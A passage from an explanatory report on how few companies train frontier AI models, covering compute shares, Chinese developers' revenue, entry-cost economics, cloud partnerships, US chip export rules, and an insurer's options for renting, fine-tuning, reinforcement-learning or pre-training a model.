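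The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The five developers' share of the world's AI compute depends on how many chips were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. If the delay is three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it is six months, only about 12 million were running, and they used 51%. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own machines, which could add up to five percentage points. The five therefore probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, but they could have used slightly more than half.

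Nobody has a full breakdown of who uses the rest. According to Epoch AI, likely users include smaller language-model developers and companies that run open-weight models for customers. A large part also goes to AI unrelated to chatbots, such as systems that choose posts for an Instagram feed, generate video or support biology research.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, so a count of chip owners would include Oracle but leave out two of the three leading developers.

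The order has probably changed since the end of 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Memphis data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or half the compute xAI had been using. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. If they quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, their combined share would double in about two and a half years.

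### Chinese developers' resources

Epoch AI has not published similar estimates for Chinese developers, though it believes that the five American ones had the most compute. Spending and revenue give a rough idea of how far behind the Chinese developers are. Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimates in *Examining China's AI Financing* that China's investment in AI infrastructure is 15–20% of the American level. Individual developers can be much further behind. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

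The gap in revenue is about as wide. Six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to an October 2026 study listed on Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) gives the totals as $11 billion and $105 billion a year. These figures are annualised, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. ByteDance earns about $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Z.ai $1.8 billion, Moonshot AI $1 billion and MiniMax $0.8 billion. The $11 billion total also includes about $1 billion for DeepSeek. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reports a Rhodium estimate of half that for DeepSeek, which would still leave the ratio close to a tenth.

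The comparison makes the Chinese companies look smaller than they are in two ways. First, 张 notes in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a Chinese-language article on the study, that the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover the sale of access to models and leave out other AI business. Second, when a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can sell the same model. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026 and at first handled 88% of the model's traffic on OpenRouter. Within 20 days, 26 competitors were offering it and Z.ai's share had fallen to 22%. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of how widely people use these companies' models, though it is a reasonable guide to what the companies can afford to train next.

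Z.ai's annualised revenue grew 15-fold in six months to $1 billion, according to KrASIA's *China’s Z.ai reaches USD 1 billion in ARR*.

### What "few" can fairly mean

The table applies the four tests to the five American developers and the six Chinese ones.

| Developer | Notable models in 2025 | Listed above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025 | Capability in late 2026 | Among the five largest users of compute |
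|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | Yes | Leading | Yes |
| Google | 12 | Yes | Leading | Yes |
| Anthropic | 7 | Yes | Leading | Yes |
| xAI | 5 | Yes | Behind the leaders | Yes |
| Meta | 3 | Yes | Behind the leaders | Yes |
| Alibaba | 11 | No | Some months behind | No |
| DeepSeek | 4 | No | Some months behind | No |
| ByteDance | 3 | Yes | Some months behind | No |
| Moonshot AI | 3 | No | Some months behind | No |
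| Z.ai | 3 | Yes | Some months behind | No |
| MiniMax | 2 | No | Some months behind | No |

A "no" in the compute column is weaker evidence than a "yes", because Epoch AI thought another 22 models were below 10²⁵ FLOP but could not rule out that they were above it.

If "frontier" means the strongest models available to the public, three companies train them. Five have computing power on the largest scale. Between ten and twenty organisations train their own large general-purpose models, including the Chinese developers in the table and others such as Tencent, Meituan, Mistral and Nvidia. Many organisations train models of some kind. By May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10²³ FLOP to train, and smaller models are far more common. A researcher who wants to work on the most capable models has about three employers to choose from. The insurer only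 needs a model good enough to read claims, so it can choose from more than ten suppliers.

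## Explaining why the number stays small

Three companies lead and ten to twenty follow because leading costs far more than following. A developer pays for a model before it has any customers, and a market produces enough revenue to cover only a limited number of investments that large. As the market grows, the leaders also spend more on each new model, so growth does not necessarily make room for newcomers.

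### A large bill before the first sale

Korinek and Vipra (2024) give the fullest economic account in *Concentrating Intelligence*, which divides a developer's costs into three parts. Pre-training is a large fixed cost, which stays the same however many people use the model. Fine-tuning the model for a particular use adds a smaller fixed cost. Running the model costs little per request. If a model costs $1 billion to train, training costs $1,000 per customer with a million customers and $10 with a hundred million. A newcomer with few customers has to charge more or lose money.

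A developer can also spread the cost of training a model across customers in many industries, because the same model can read insurance claims, check code and plan holidays. An insurer that trained its own frontier model would have to recover the whole cost from its insurance business.

*The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a theoretical paper on automation, reduces the decision to one condition. A developer trains a model when

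**(price − running cost) × expected lifetime usage ≥ training cost**

where the paper discounts later usage because money earned later is worth less. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion and earns $2 above running cost on every million tokens. It needs to sell five quadrillion tokens before customers abandon the model for a better one.

### Chips, data and people

Besides money, a newcomer needs computing power, the largest of three inputs that Korinek and Vipra examine. Researchers have found regularities, called scaling laws, that predict how much a model improves with more training compute. These make it less risky to commit large sums, but they also give every developer a reason to buy more chips. Korinek and Vipra cite an early-2024 estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. The leading developers can also make entry more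 expensive by buying computing power themselves. By May 2026 the price of a chip-hour had risen about 30% that year, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

Companies that already own a lot of training data have an advantage. Google can train on YouTube, Meta on Facebook and Instagram, and xAI on posts from X. Other sources have become harder to use. Korinek and Vipra cite a survey in which 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Developers can make synthetic data instead, but that takes computing power, so they need more chips.

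Researchers tend to go where the compute is. They need thousands of chips to test whether a new training method works at scale, and some employers offer access to chips as a reason to join. Researchers also learn from strong colleagues, so a newcomer often has to pay extra to hire them away from a leading company. Training more researchers takes years, and universities have trouble keeping the people who would teach them. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022. When Meta tried to catch up in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered researchers very large pay packages and promised "industry-leading levels of compute".

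These advantages build on each other. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which compute leads to better models, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for more compute. University groups can still study smaller models and more efficient methods but may be unable to reproduce a frontier developer's results.

### A formula for the number of developers

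*Sunk costs and market structure* (Sutton, 1991) examines how many developers a market can support when firms must spend money they cannot get back. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) gives a simple version of the theory. Firms first decide whether to pay a fixed cost, F, to enter the market. Those that enter then compete for customers. To find how many firms enter, we work backwards. We calculate what each firm would earn with n firms in the market, then find the largest n for which those earnings are at least F.

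Suppose that buyers spend a total of S a year, whatever the price, and that n equal firms sell the same product at the same running cost per unit. Each firm chooses how much to sell, given what the others are selling, and the price adjusts until buyers take everything. Economists call this Cournot competition. A firm that sells more wins a larger share of the spending but also pushes the price down. When no firm gains by changing its quantity,

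**price = running cost × n ÷ (n − 1)**

With four firms the price is a third above running cost, and with ten it is a ninth above. Each firm takes in S/n and keeps a fraction 1/n of that after running costs, which leaves S/n² to cover F. Firms keep entering until the next one could not cover F, so the number of firms is roughly

**n ≈ √(S ÷ F)**

| Case | Buyers spend (S) | Fixed cost per firm (F) | Firms | Revenue per firm | Left after running costs |
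|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $160 billion | $10 billion | 4 | $40 billion | $10 billion |
| Lower fixed cost | $160 billion | $1.6 billion | 10 | $16 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Market quadruples | $640 billion | $10 billion | 8 | $80 billion | $10 billion |
| Market and fixed cost both quadruple | $640 billion | $40 billion | 4 | $160 billion | $40 billion |

A market four times as large supports only twice as many firms, because each extra firm lowers the price they can all charge. If the fixed cost grows as fast as the market, the number of firms stays the same.

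The starting case uses round numbers that are roughly the right size for late 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and the six leading Chinese developers together earn about $116 billion a year from AI, excluding Google's revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was spending on R&D compute at an annual rate of at least $9 billion. F has to be a yearly figure because a developer that stops training new models soon falls behind. Errors in the inputs have a limited effect on the answer, since doubling S or halving F raises it by only 41%.

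Still, the formula is better at predicting whether the number of developers will rise or fall than at predicting the exact number. Real developers differ in size and sell different products, and total spending changes when prices do. Some also have other income. Google can pay for models with its advertising revenue, and Meta could give its Llama models away because its main business is advertising too. Investors can also fund a developer for years before it covers its costs.

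The result also depends on how firms compete. If two firms sell identical products and compete on price, each can win every customer by charging slightly less than the other, so the price falls to running cost and neither recovers F. In an MIT lecture on market entry, the economist Glenn Ellison shows that a second firm that foresees this will stay out, which leaves a monopoly. Tougher price competition can therefore lead to fewer firms. Symeonidis (1997) found some evidence of this in British manufacturing between 1958 and 1977. After the country abolished its cartels, industries with more intense price competition became more concentrated.

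### Why a growing market may not help

The formula treats F as given, but Sutton's more important point for AI is that firms can choose to raise it. Ford and Stern explain that once a market is large enough, firms start to compete by spending more on quality, for example through research. If they raise that spending far enough, the number of firms falls as the market grows. In Ford and Stern's numerical example, the change comes when the market has about three firms. Buyers still benefit in that example, because quality rises much faster than price. A small number of developers therefore does not by itself show that customers are worse off.

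Anthropic's accounts fit this pattern. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI expected its compute spending to rise from about $3 billion to $6 billion in the next quarter. Symeonidis's evidence also fits. In British industries that spent little on advertising or research, larger markets were less concentrated, but that relationship did not hold in industries that spent heavily on either.

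Ellison also describes a theory by Avner Shaked and Sutton about products that differ in quality. If a better product costs only a little more to supply, every buyer will choose the best one once prices fall close to cost. Weaker firms then have no customers, and the market holds only a few firms even if entry is almost free. If better quality costs much more to supply, some buyers prefer a cheaper product and many firms can survive.

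The market for language models seems to have some of each. The insurer might want the strongest model for a disputed injury claim, where the cost of running it is tiny compared with the payout, and a cheap one for sorting the post. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of traffic on the OpenRouter marketplace, found a similar division, with closed models dominating expensive, heavily used services and open-weight models handling large volumes at low cost. Overall, a model's price had little relationship to how much people used it, so a much cheaper model does not automatically take the leaders' customers. This may be why a few leaders can coexist with a larger number of followers.

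### Who left and who got in

Three well-funded American start-ups gave up much of their independence in 2024. In March, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, one of the 12 developers known to have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It also paid Inflection $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google did with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing was an important reason for all three deals. That is plausible, although a start-up with too few customers might have made the same deal even if training costs had stayed flat.

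xAI is the best evidence that newcomers can get in. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model ranked among the top three on LMSYS, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two models. Korinek and Vipra concluded that the frontier was open to anyone willing to spend enough. But xAI was unusual in having both Musk's money and a close relationship with X.

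Staying at the top has been harder. By late 2026 xAI's models were behind those of the leaders, and it had agreed to rent its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, to Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. xAI has not left the market, since it also planned a large expansion of the second site. The deal shows one way AI differs from Sutton's theory. A developer can rent its chips to a rival, whereas a steel company can do little with a mill except make steel. This makes the buildings and chips less risky than they appear, though the developer cannot recover the money it spent on training.

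Two newer entrants, Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and Reflection AI, which plans to release open-weight models, each raised about $2 billion in 2025. That would pay for less than three months of R&D compute at Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026. Neither company had a model among the very strongest by the end of that year. They could still do well with cheaper or more specialised models, and investors may be betting on a new training method that needs less compute.

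### The case that the lead is worth little

There is a good argument that none of these barriers matters much. GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals when Vipra and Korinek first studied the market in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), and they expected the most capable models to tend towards a natural monopoly, in which one company can serve the market more cheaply than several. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, and users would have preferred the top developer's model to the fourth-placed developer's only 57.7% of the time. OpenAI had cut its cost of generating text by 92% in under 20 months, and many observers thought that the leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs.

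Followers can also learn from the leaders without repeating their experiments, and Denain and Wu list several ways. Ideas spread through publications and rumours, and a follower can study how a rival's model behaves to work out how its developer built it. Even knowing that something is possible saves time, because a team can stop looking elsewhere.

A follower can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It sends a stronger model many questions and fine-tunes its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic accused MiniMax of doing this with more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, more than it attributed to DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. Anthropic competes with all three, and the number of exchanges does not show how much MiniMax's models improved. Z.ai may have done something similar, since its GLM-5 model often identified itself as Claude, but the model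 could have picked that up from AI-generated text on the web.

Cheaper followers affect the leaders' prices even when customers don't switch. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek's low prices have set the price level for Chinese developers since early 2025, even among customers who never switched to it. A credible threat to leave can be enough to get a discount. The insurer could use a quote for running an open-weight model when it negotiates its next contract, whether or not it wants to run one.

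*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) goes further and treats these models as a commodity. It traces the change to February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA model, and calls that model a serious frontier-capable alternative. Korinek and Vipra describe the same model as clearly below the frontier at release. Both descriptions could be fair for different users, since a model can be good enough for many jobs without being one of the best.

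### Why matching last year's model is not enough

The count of 16 developers is less impressive than it sounds, because a developer could have passed the original GPT-4 and still been well behind OpenAI's best model. The original GPT-4 was already 20 months old, and OpenAI had updated its models seven times since its release. The LMSYS scores imply that users would have preferred OpenAI's best model to the original GPT-4 about 71% of the time.

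Old models also lose customers quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) tracks model versions on OpenRouter and finds that they lose share within the applications that use them, as developers switch to other versions. Switching is unusually easy for OpenRouter's customers, and large companies that have tested a model with their own systems probably move more slowly. Even so, a company that matches last year's best model starts selling when many of the best-paying customers are already moving on. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own frontier models, similarly argues that any fixed level of ability soon becomes cheap, but by then it lags what others may have.

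The evidence on prices has changed too, at least for Anthropic. Its accounts imply that it spent under $3 billion on computing for customers in the first half of 2026, less than a quarter of its revenue of around $12 billion in the second quarter alone. In the four-firm example above, running costs take up three quarters of revenue. Anthropic's much wider margin suggests that customers do not see rival models as interchangeable. Anthropic has spent much of that margin on research.

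Distillation also has a limit, since a follower can only copy a model it can access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading developers have internal systems more capable than those they sell. They also publish less about their methods than they did before ChatGPT. Korinek and Vipra warn that a developer with better internal models could use them to build the next ones faster and pull further ahead. Their evidence in 2024 was that AI produced over a quarter of Google's new code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, yet three of them are still close together, so this advantage has not yet produced a single winner.

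The gap between the cost of leading and the cost of following may keep growing. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which a frontier training run costs $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030, while a good-enough copy costs about $5 million. These figures are projections, and the scenario starts with a $1.5 billion run in 2026, well above the known estimates for real runs. But it describes a plausible market, in which a few expensive models do the hardest work and cheap ones do most of the rest. Vipra and Korinek's 2023 prediction has partly held up. Competition behind the frontier is intense, but the frontier has three leaders instead of one.

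### Cloud partnerships and competition authorities

Most start-ups cannot afford their own data centres, so they depend on large cloud companies. Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024 and was its exclusive cloud provider. Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic and rent it chips. These deals gave both start-ups the means to compete with Google, and gave the cloud companies a stake in their own rivals. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that one company can be a developer's supplier, investor and competitor at the same time. Such a company can reserve scarce chips for itself and build its own model into software that customers already use.

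Korinek and Vipra worried that Microsoft could use its exclusive contract to hold OpenAI back while building competing models. That risk has since shrunk. OpenAI signed cloud deals with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, and Anthropic now rents computing capacity from several companies, including xAI. A small start-up that relies on one provider's credits has much less choice than a developer with enough revenue to use several providers.

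Competition authorities have studied these partnerships more than they have restricted them. In July 2024, American, British and EU authorities issued a joint statement of concern about control over chips and other inputs, and about deals between firms that could weaken competition. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) then published a staff report on the deals that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had made with AI developers. Staff warned that the deals could limit rivals' access to chips and engineers, make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information. The report did not block any deal. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority reviewed Microsoft's hiring from Inflection as a merger and cleared it in September 2024. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger review.

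The FTC opened a new investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies in September 2026, but Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, reports that it concerns possible harm to consumers. It is therefore not evidence that the FTC is about to break up the cloud partnerships.

### The American chip rule

Chinese developers also face a legal barrier that money alone cannot remove. The United States already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 blocks much of this renting. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the existing restrictions.

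According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips that will go into data centres providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the US government fears that buyers there could pass them on to China. Many shipments to American-owned companies in those countries are exempt.

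The rule raises F for Chinese developers, who may have to use slower chips, pay more or wait longer. The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses its overseas access entirely. Such a delay would matter a great deal because models lose customers within months.

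The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect, which will depend on how many licences the government grants and how well it enforces the limits. Chinese developers could also keep training on Chinese-made chips, which Meituan says it has already used. If those chips improve quickly, the rule may delay Chinese developers without removing them from the market.

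## Deciding whether to rent, adapt or train a model

Training a frontier model is far too expensive for an insurer, which has cheaper options. It can rent a model through an API, fine-tune an open-weight model, train that model further by reinforcement learning on its own claims, or pre-train a smaller model from scratch. The table's figures for renting and fine-tuning are rough estimates for a company of this kind, and the other figures are based on published cases.

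| Option | Data | People | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API with instructions and retrieved documents | Company documents and a few hundred test cases | Two to five software engineers | About $10,000 a year in fees for 200,000 claims | Weeks to a first version |
| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | Thousands of checked examples | One or two machine-learning engineers, plus experts to check examples | Often under $1,000 for computing, and far more for the examples | One to three months |
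| Reinforcement learning | Many realistic tasks, each with a reliable score | A few people for a narrow task, up to about 60 for a main product | Thousands to many millions of dollars for computing | Months, then repeated |
| Pre-training from scratch | Hundreds of billions of tokens or more | Roughly ten to 70 researchers | Millions of dollars for a small model | About two months per run, after long preparation |

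### Renting a model through an API

An AI engineer would usually start with written instructions and retrieval, which means looking up relevant documents and adding them to the text the model receives. Software cuts the insurer's policies into passages, and a small model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a claim about a burst pipe arrives, the software finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the claim's and adds them to the request. If the policy wording changes, an engineer can replace the document without retraining a model.

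Suppose the agent uses 50,000 tokens on a typical claim and the insurer receives 200,000 claims a year. That is 10 billion tokens a year, which cost $10,000 at $1 per million. Even at ten times that price, the fees would probably be lower than one engineer's pay.

The software company Intercom used rented models to more than double the success rate of Fin, its customer-service agent, before it trained its own model to write the answers. Fin resolved 23% of customers' issues at its launch, according to VentureBeat. It resolved 51% when running on Claude without customisation, according to a case study by Anthropic, and an average of 56% within a customer's first 30 days, according to one by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. These rates come from different groups of customers, so the comparison is rough. AWS describes 15 to 20 components in Fin, each using a model suited to its job, such as checking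 answers or compliance with policies.

An engineer can find out whether renting is the wrong choice by sorting the agent's mistakes by cause. If the model never received the right policy passage, the fix is better retrieval. If it had the passage, clear instructions and several worked examples, and still makes the same mistake, fine-tuning may help. High fees or slow answers can also justify a change, but the insurer should first try a smaller rented model, caching and routing.

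### Fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter in a model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them.

Most of a language model's parameters are in large grids of numbers called matrices. One matrix, W, might have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. The model multiplies it by a list of inputs, x. LoRA adds two thin matrices. A has r rows and 8,192 columns, and B has 8,192 rows and r columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W. The layer then calculates:

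**output = Wx + BAx**

The rank r limits how many independent ways the correction can change the output. With r set to 16, A and B together contain 262,144 numbers, 0.4% as many as W. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves as before. Training adjusts only A and B. LoRA works well when a new task needs a fairly simple change to what the model already does. After training, an engineer can add BA to W, so that the model runs as fast as the original, or store A and B as a small separate file. With separate files, one server can hold one base model and load different files for motor claims and home claims.

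LoRA also saves memory. Full fine-tuning commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the training program stores several extra numbers for each one. A 14-billion-parameter model would need 224 gigabytes, more than two H100s can hold. With LoRA, the unchanged parameters take 28 gigabytes and the added parameters take little memory, so one H100 is enough.

The computing costs much less than the examples. If the insurer has 5,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each and trains on them three times, the run takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which costs around $4 at a utilisation of 0.35 and $2 per chip-hour. If an experienced claims handler spends ten minutes checking each example, all 5,000 take about 830 hours.

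The insurer doesn't need its own chips either. Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's start-up, runs a paid fine-tuning service called Tinker, which it opened to all customers in December 2025, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). The customer supplies data and training code, and Tinker does the work of an infrastructure engineer, handling the machines, scheduling and hardware failures. It uses LoRA so that several training jobs can share the same hardware, according to The Decoder, and offers models as large as Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen. Customers pay per million tokens, according to *Thinking Machines*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. The insurer still has to prepare examples and test the result.

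Fine-tuning suits narrow tasks that a company repeats very often. The Fin product page describes small models for recognising a customer's language, summarising the problem and deciding when to involve a person. The last is over 98% accurate and half a second faster than a large language model. But the savings can be modest. Intercom's 14-billion-parameter summariser costs only 12.5% less than a frontier model. At that rate, the insurer would save $1,250 a year on its $10,000 bill, too little to pay for the training examples.

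Fine-tuning was the wrong choice if a newer rented model, given the same documents, does just as well on the company's tests. This is a risk because open-weight models start some months behind the best closed ones. In Cognition's *Kimi K2.7 and GLM 5.2 Now Available in Devin Desktop and CLI* (2026), for example, the better of two open-weight models scored 43.0% on a coding test, compared with 51.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Having to retrain whenever a policy changes is also a bad sign, because it means the company is using training to store facts that belong in a document.

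### Reinforcement learning on the company's own tasks

For reinforcement learning, the insurer would need a copy of its claims system where a model could practise on closed claims, and a reliable way to score each attempt. Scoring is difficult even in programming, where software can run tests. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two problems. The model gets a score only after a long series of actions, so it is hard to tell which ones helped, and the tests are slow, costly and sometimes unreliable. Scoring is probably harder in insurance, since two experienced handlers can disagree about a payment and a fraud may be discovered a year later.

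Cursor's Composer 2 is one of the best-documented cases. Cursor started with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which scored 36.0% on a test that Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. After further training, Composer 2 scored 61.3%, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2% and GPT-5.4 at 63.9%. The gain was much smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public programming test. Composer 2 scored 73.7% there, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's harness and 73.0% in Moonshot's own tests. The training may have improved the model's fit with Cursor's harness more than it improved its programming ability. That doesn't explain everything, because Composer 2 beat Moonshot's figure for Kimi K2.5 by 11 points on Terminal-Bench, another public test. A better fit is still valuable to Cursor's customers, because they use the model inside that harness.

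Cursor needed a lot of equipment for this. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a training job that used AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four, and a system that can run hundreds of thousands of separate practice environments per cluster. According to the marketing agency Digital Applied, post-training the earlier Composer 1.5 took more compute than pre-training its base model.

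A company can start much smaller. Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, began with a few interns and 32 Nvidia H200 chips, according to ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a summary of a talk by Cognition's research lead. At $3 per chip-hour, 32 chips cost about $2,300 a day. The interns trained a model to write faster code for AI chips, a narrow task that a computer can score. Cognition later used thousands of newer GB200 chips for its SWE-1.6 coding model. Even 2,000 of them at the same price would cost $4.3 million a month. Cognition can afford this because it has raised over $1 billion and reached annualised revenue of $492 million, according to The Decoder.

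Cognition also worked with Applied Compute on a model that looks for bugs in new code. The frontier models good enough for the job had proved too slow and expensive to run on demand. In *Introducing SWE-Check*, Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured the model with an F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that are correct with the share of real bugs it finds. On bugs similar to its training data, the model started 0.09 behind Claude Opus 4.6, and reinforcement learning closed the gap. On bugs from Cognition's own code, which the model had not seen in training, the gap fell from 0.49 to 0.29. The model also ran about ten times faster.

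A specialised model may therefore match a frontier model on familiar cases and still do worse on new ones. For the insurer, a new case could be an unusual storm or a policy it has just started selling. The insurer's tests should include claims made after the training period and claims on products missing from the training data.

The choice of reward can also cause problems. Early versions of the bug finder flagged many harmless changes, so Feng and colleagues gave more weight to avoiding false alarms. When they rewarded accuracy and speed together from the start, the model tended to become fast and shallow. It did better when they trained it for accuracy first and later added a penalty for slowness, based on how long users had waited before switching to something else.

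*An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes side effects in a larger model. SWE-1.6 scored 11% higher than its predecessor on a public test, but it also overthought problems and checked its own work too much. It learned to search through files with terminal commands, which users might have to approve every 10 to 20 seconds. If a model's test score rises while users complain more, the company is probably rewarding the wrong thing.

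In March 2026 Intercom replaced the rented model that wrote Fin's answers with its own model, Apex, built on an open-weight model that it did not name. Apex resolved 73.1% of issues, against 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, at about a fifth of the cost. Intercom reported in *Announcing Fin Apex* that one large customer's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75%. But Fin had recently been running on Claude Sonnet 4.0, an older model, so Intercom could have achieved some of that improvement by renting a newer one.

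Fin resolves about two million issues a week, and Intercom charges $0.99 for each. Raising the resolution rate from 71.1% to 73.1% would add about 56,000 resolutions a week, worth $2.9 million a year. Intercom's AI group grew from about six people to 60 in three years. If each person cost $250,000 a year, the group would cost $15 million. The extra resolutions would not cover that, so the investment depends on lower running costs and on winning more customers. Intercom also argues that a company using the same rented model as its competitors has no lasting advantage. Cursor has a similar reason to train, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding agents that compete with its product.

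Intercom has since begun selling access to its models (*Never stop disrupting yourself; introducing the Fin API platform*), so some companies can rent a specialised model instead of making one. A company that does train its own may have less usable data than it expects. Intercom excludes from training the data of customers that have agreements covering health data, host their data in Europe or Australia, or opted out earlier. For similar reasons, an insurer may be unable to use much of its most useful claims data.

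### Pre-training from scratch

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg built BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. Its dataset combined 363 billion tokens of financial text with 345 billion tokens of general text (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, *BloombergGPT*, 2023). The final training run took about 53 days on 512 Nvidia A100 chips, or about 650,000 chip-hours, which *FinGPT* (2023) values at $2.67 million.

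Bloomberg had budgeted for twice as many chip-hours, partly to allow for failures. The first attempt stalled, and Wu and colleagues stopped feeding in documents in date order. The second became unstable, and they gave up on it after four rounds of repairs. The third produced a model that beat open models of similar size on financial tasks.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month that Bloomberg published its paper. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with Bloomberg's model and with small models that other researchers had trained for a single task.

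| Task (score out of 100) | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging the tone towards a particular company or topic | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering a series of questions about financial reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |

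GPT-4 did better on four of the five tasks. BloombergGPT was better at finding names, but its financial training may not be the reason, because GPT-NeoX, a general model less than half its size, scored the same on that task. GPT-4 might have seen some of these public tests during training, and the comparison leaves out Bloomberg's private tests. But GPT-4's lead in answering questions is too large to dismiss.

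The last column supports fine-tuning for narrow tasks. Small models did best at classifying headlines and finding names, though they were less flexible. The name finder scored 83 after training on similar agreements but only 17 after training on general text. The scores for GPT-4 are more than three years old, so a current frontier model would probably do better.

Bloomberg no longer needs its own large model. Wayne Barlow, who runs products for its data terminal, said in A-Team Insight's *Inside Bloomberg’s ASKB Roadmap* that BloombergGPT was a research model and is "not used at all in any of our products." Bloomberg now combines commercial models, open-weight models and small ones it builds itself.

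The insurer has a much weaker case for pre-training than Bloomberg did. Two million old claims of 5,000 tokens each would provide 10 billion tokens, less than 3% of Bloomberg's financial text. Pre-training makes more sense for a company whose main product is a model, or one with a type of data that existing models handle badly. Poolside, which develops coding models, can now take a model from scratch to release in five to eight weeks with fewer than 70 researchers, according to ZenML. It first had to build a system that runs 10,000 to 20,000 experiments a month. Cursor is also training a larger model from scratch, with SpaceX's AI business.

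Pre-training a model is the wrong choice if an existing model reaches the same score before the company's own is ready. A company can reduce that risk by first training an open-weight model further on its own text, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, and pre-training a new model only if the result isn't good enough.

### Making a model cheaper to run

Any company that runs a model can lower the cost of each token, even if it didn't train the model. Engineers call this work "model optimisation".

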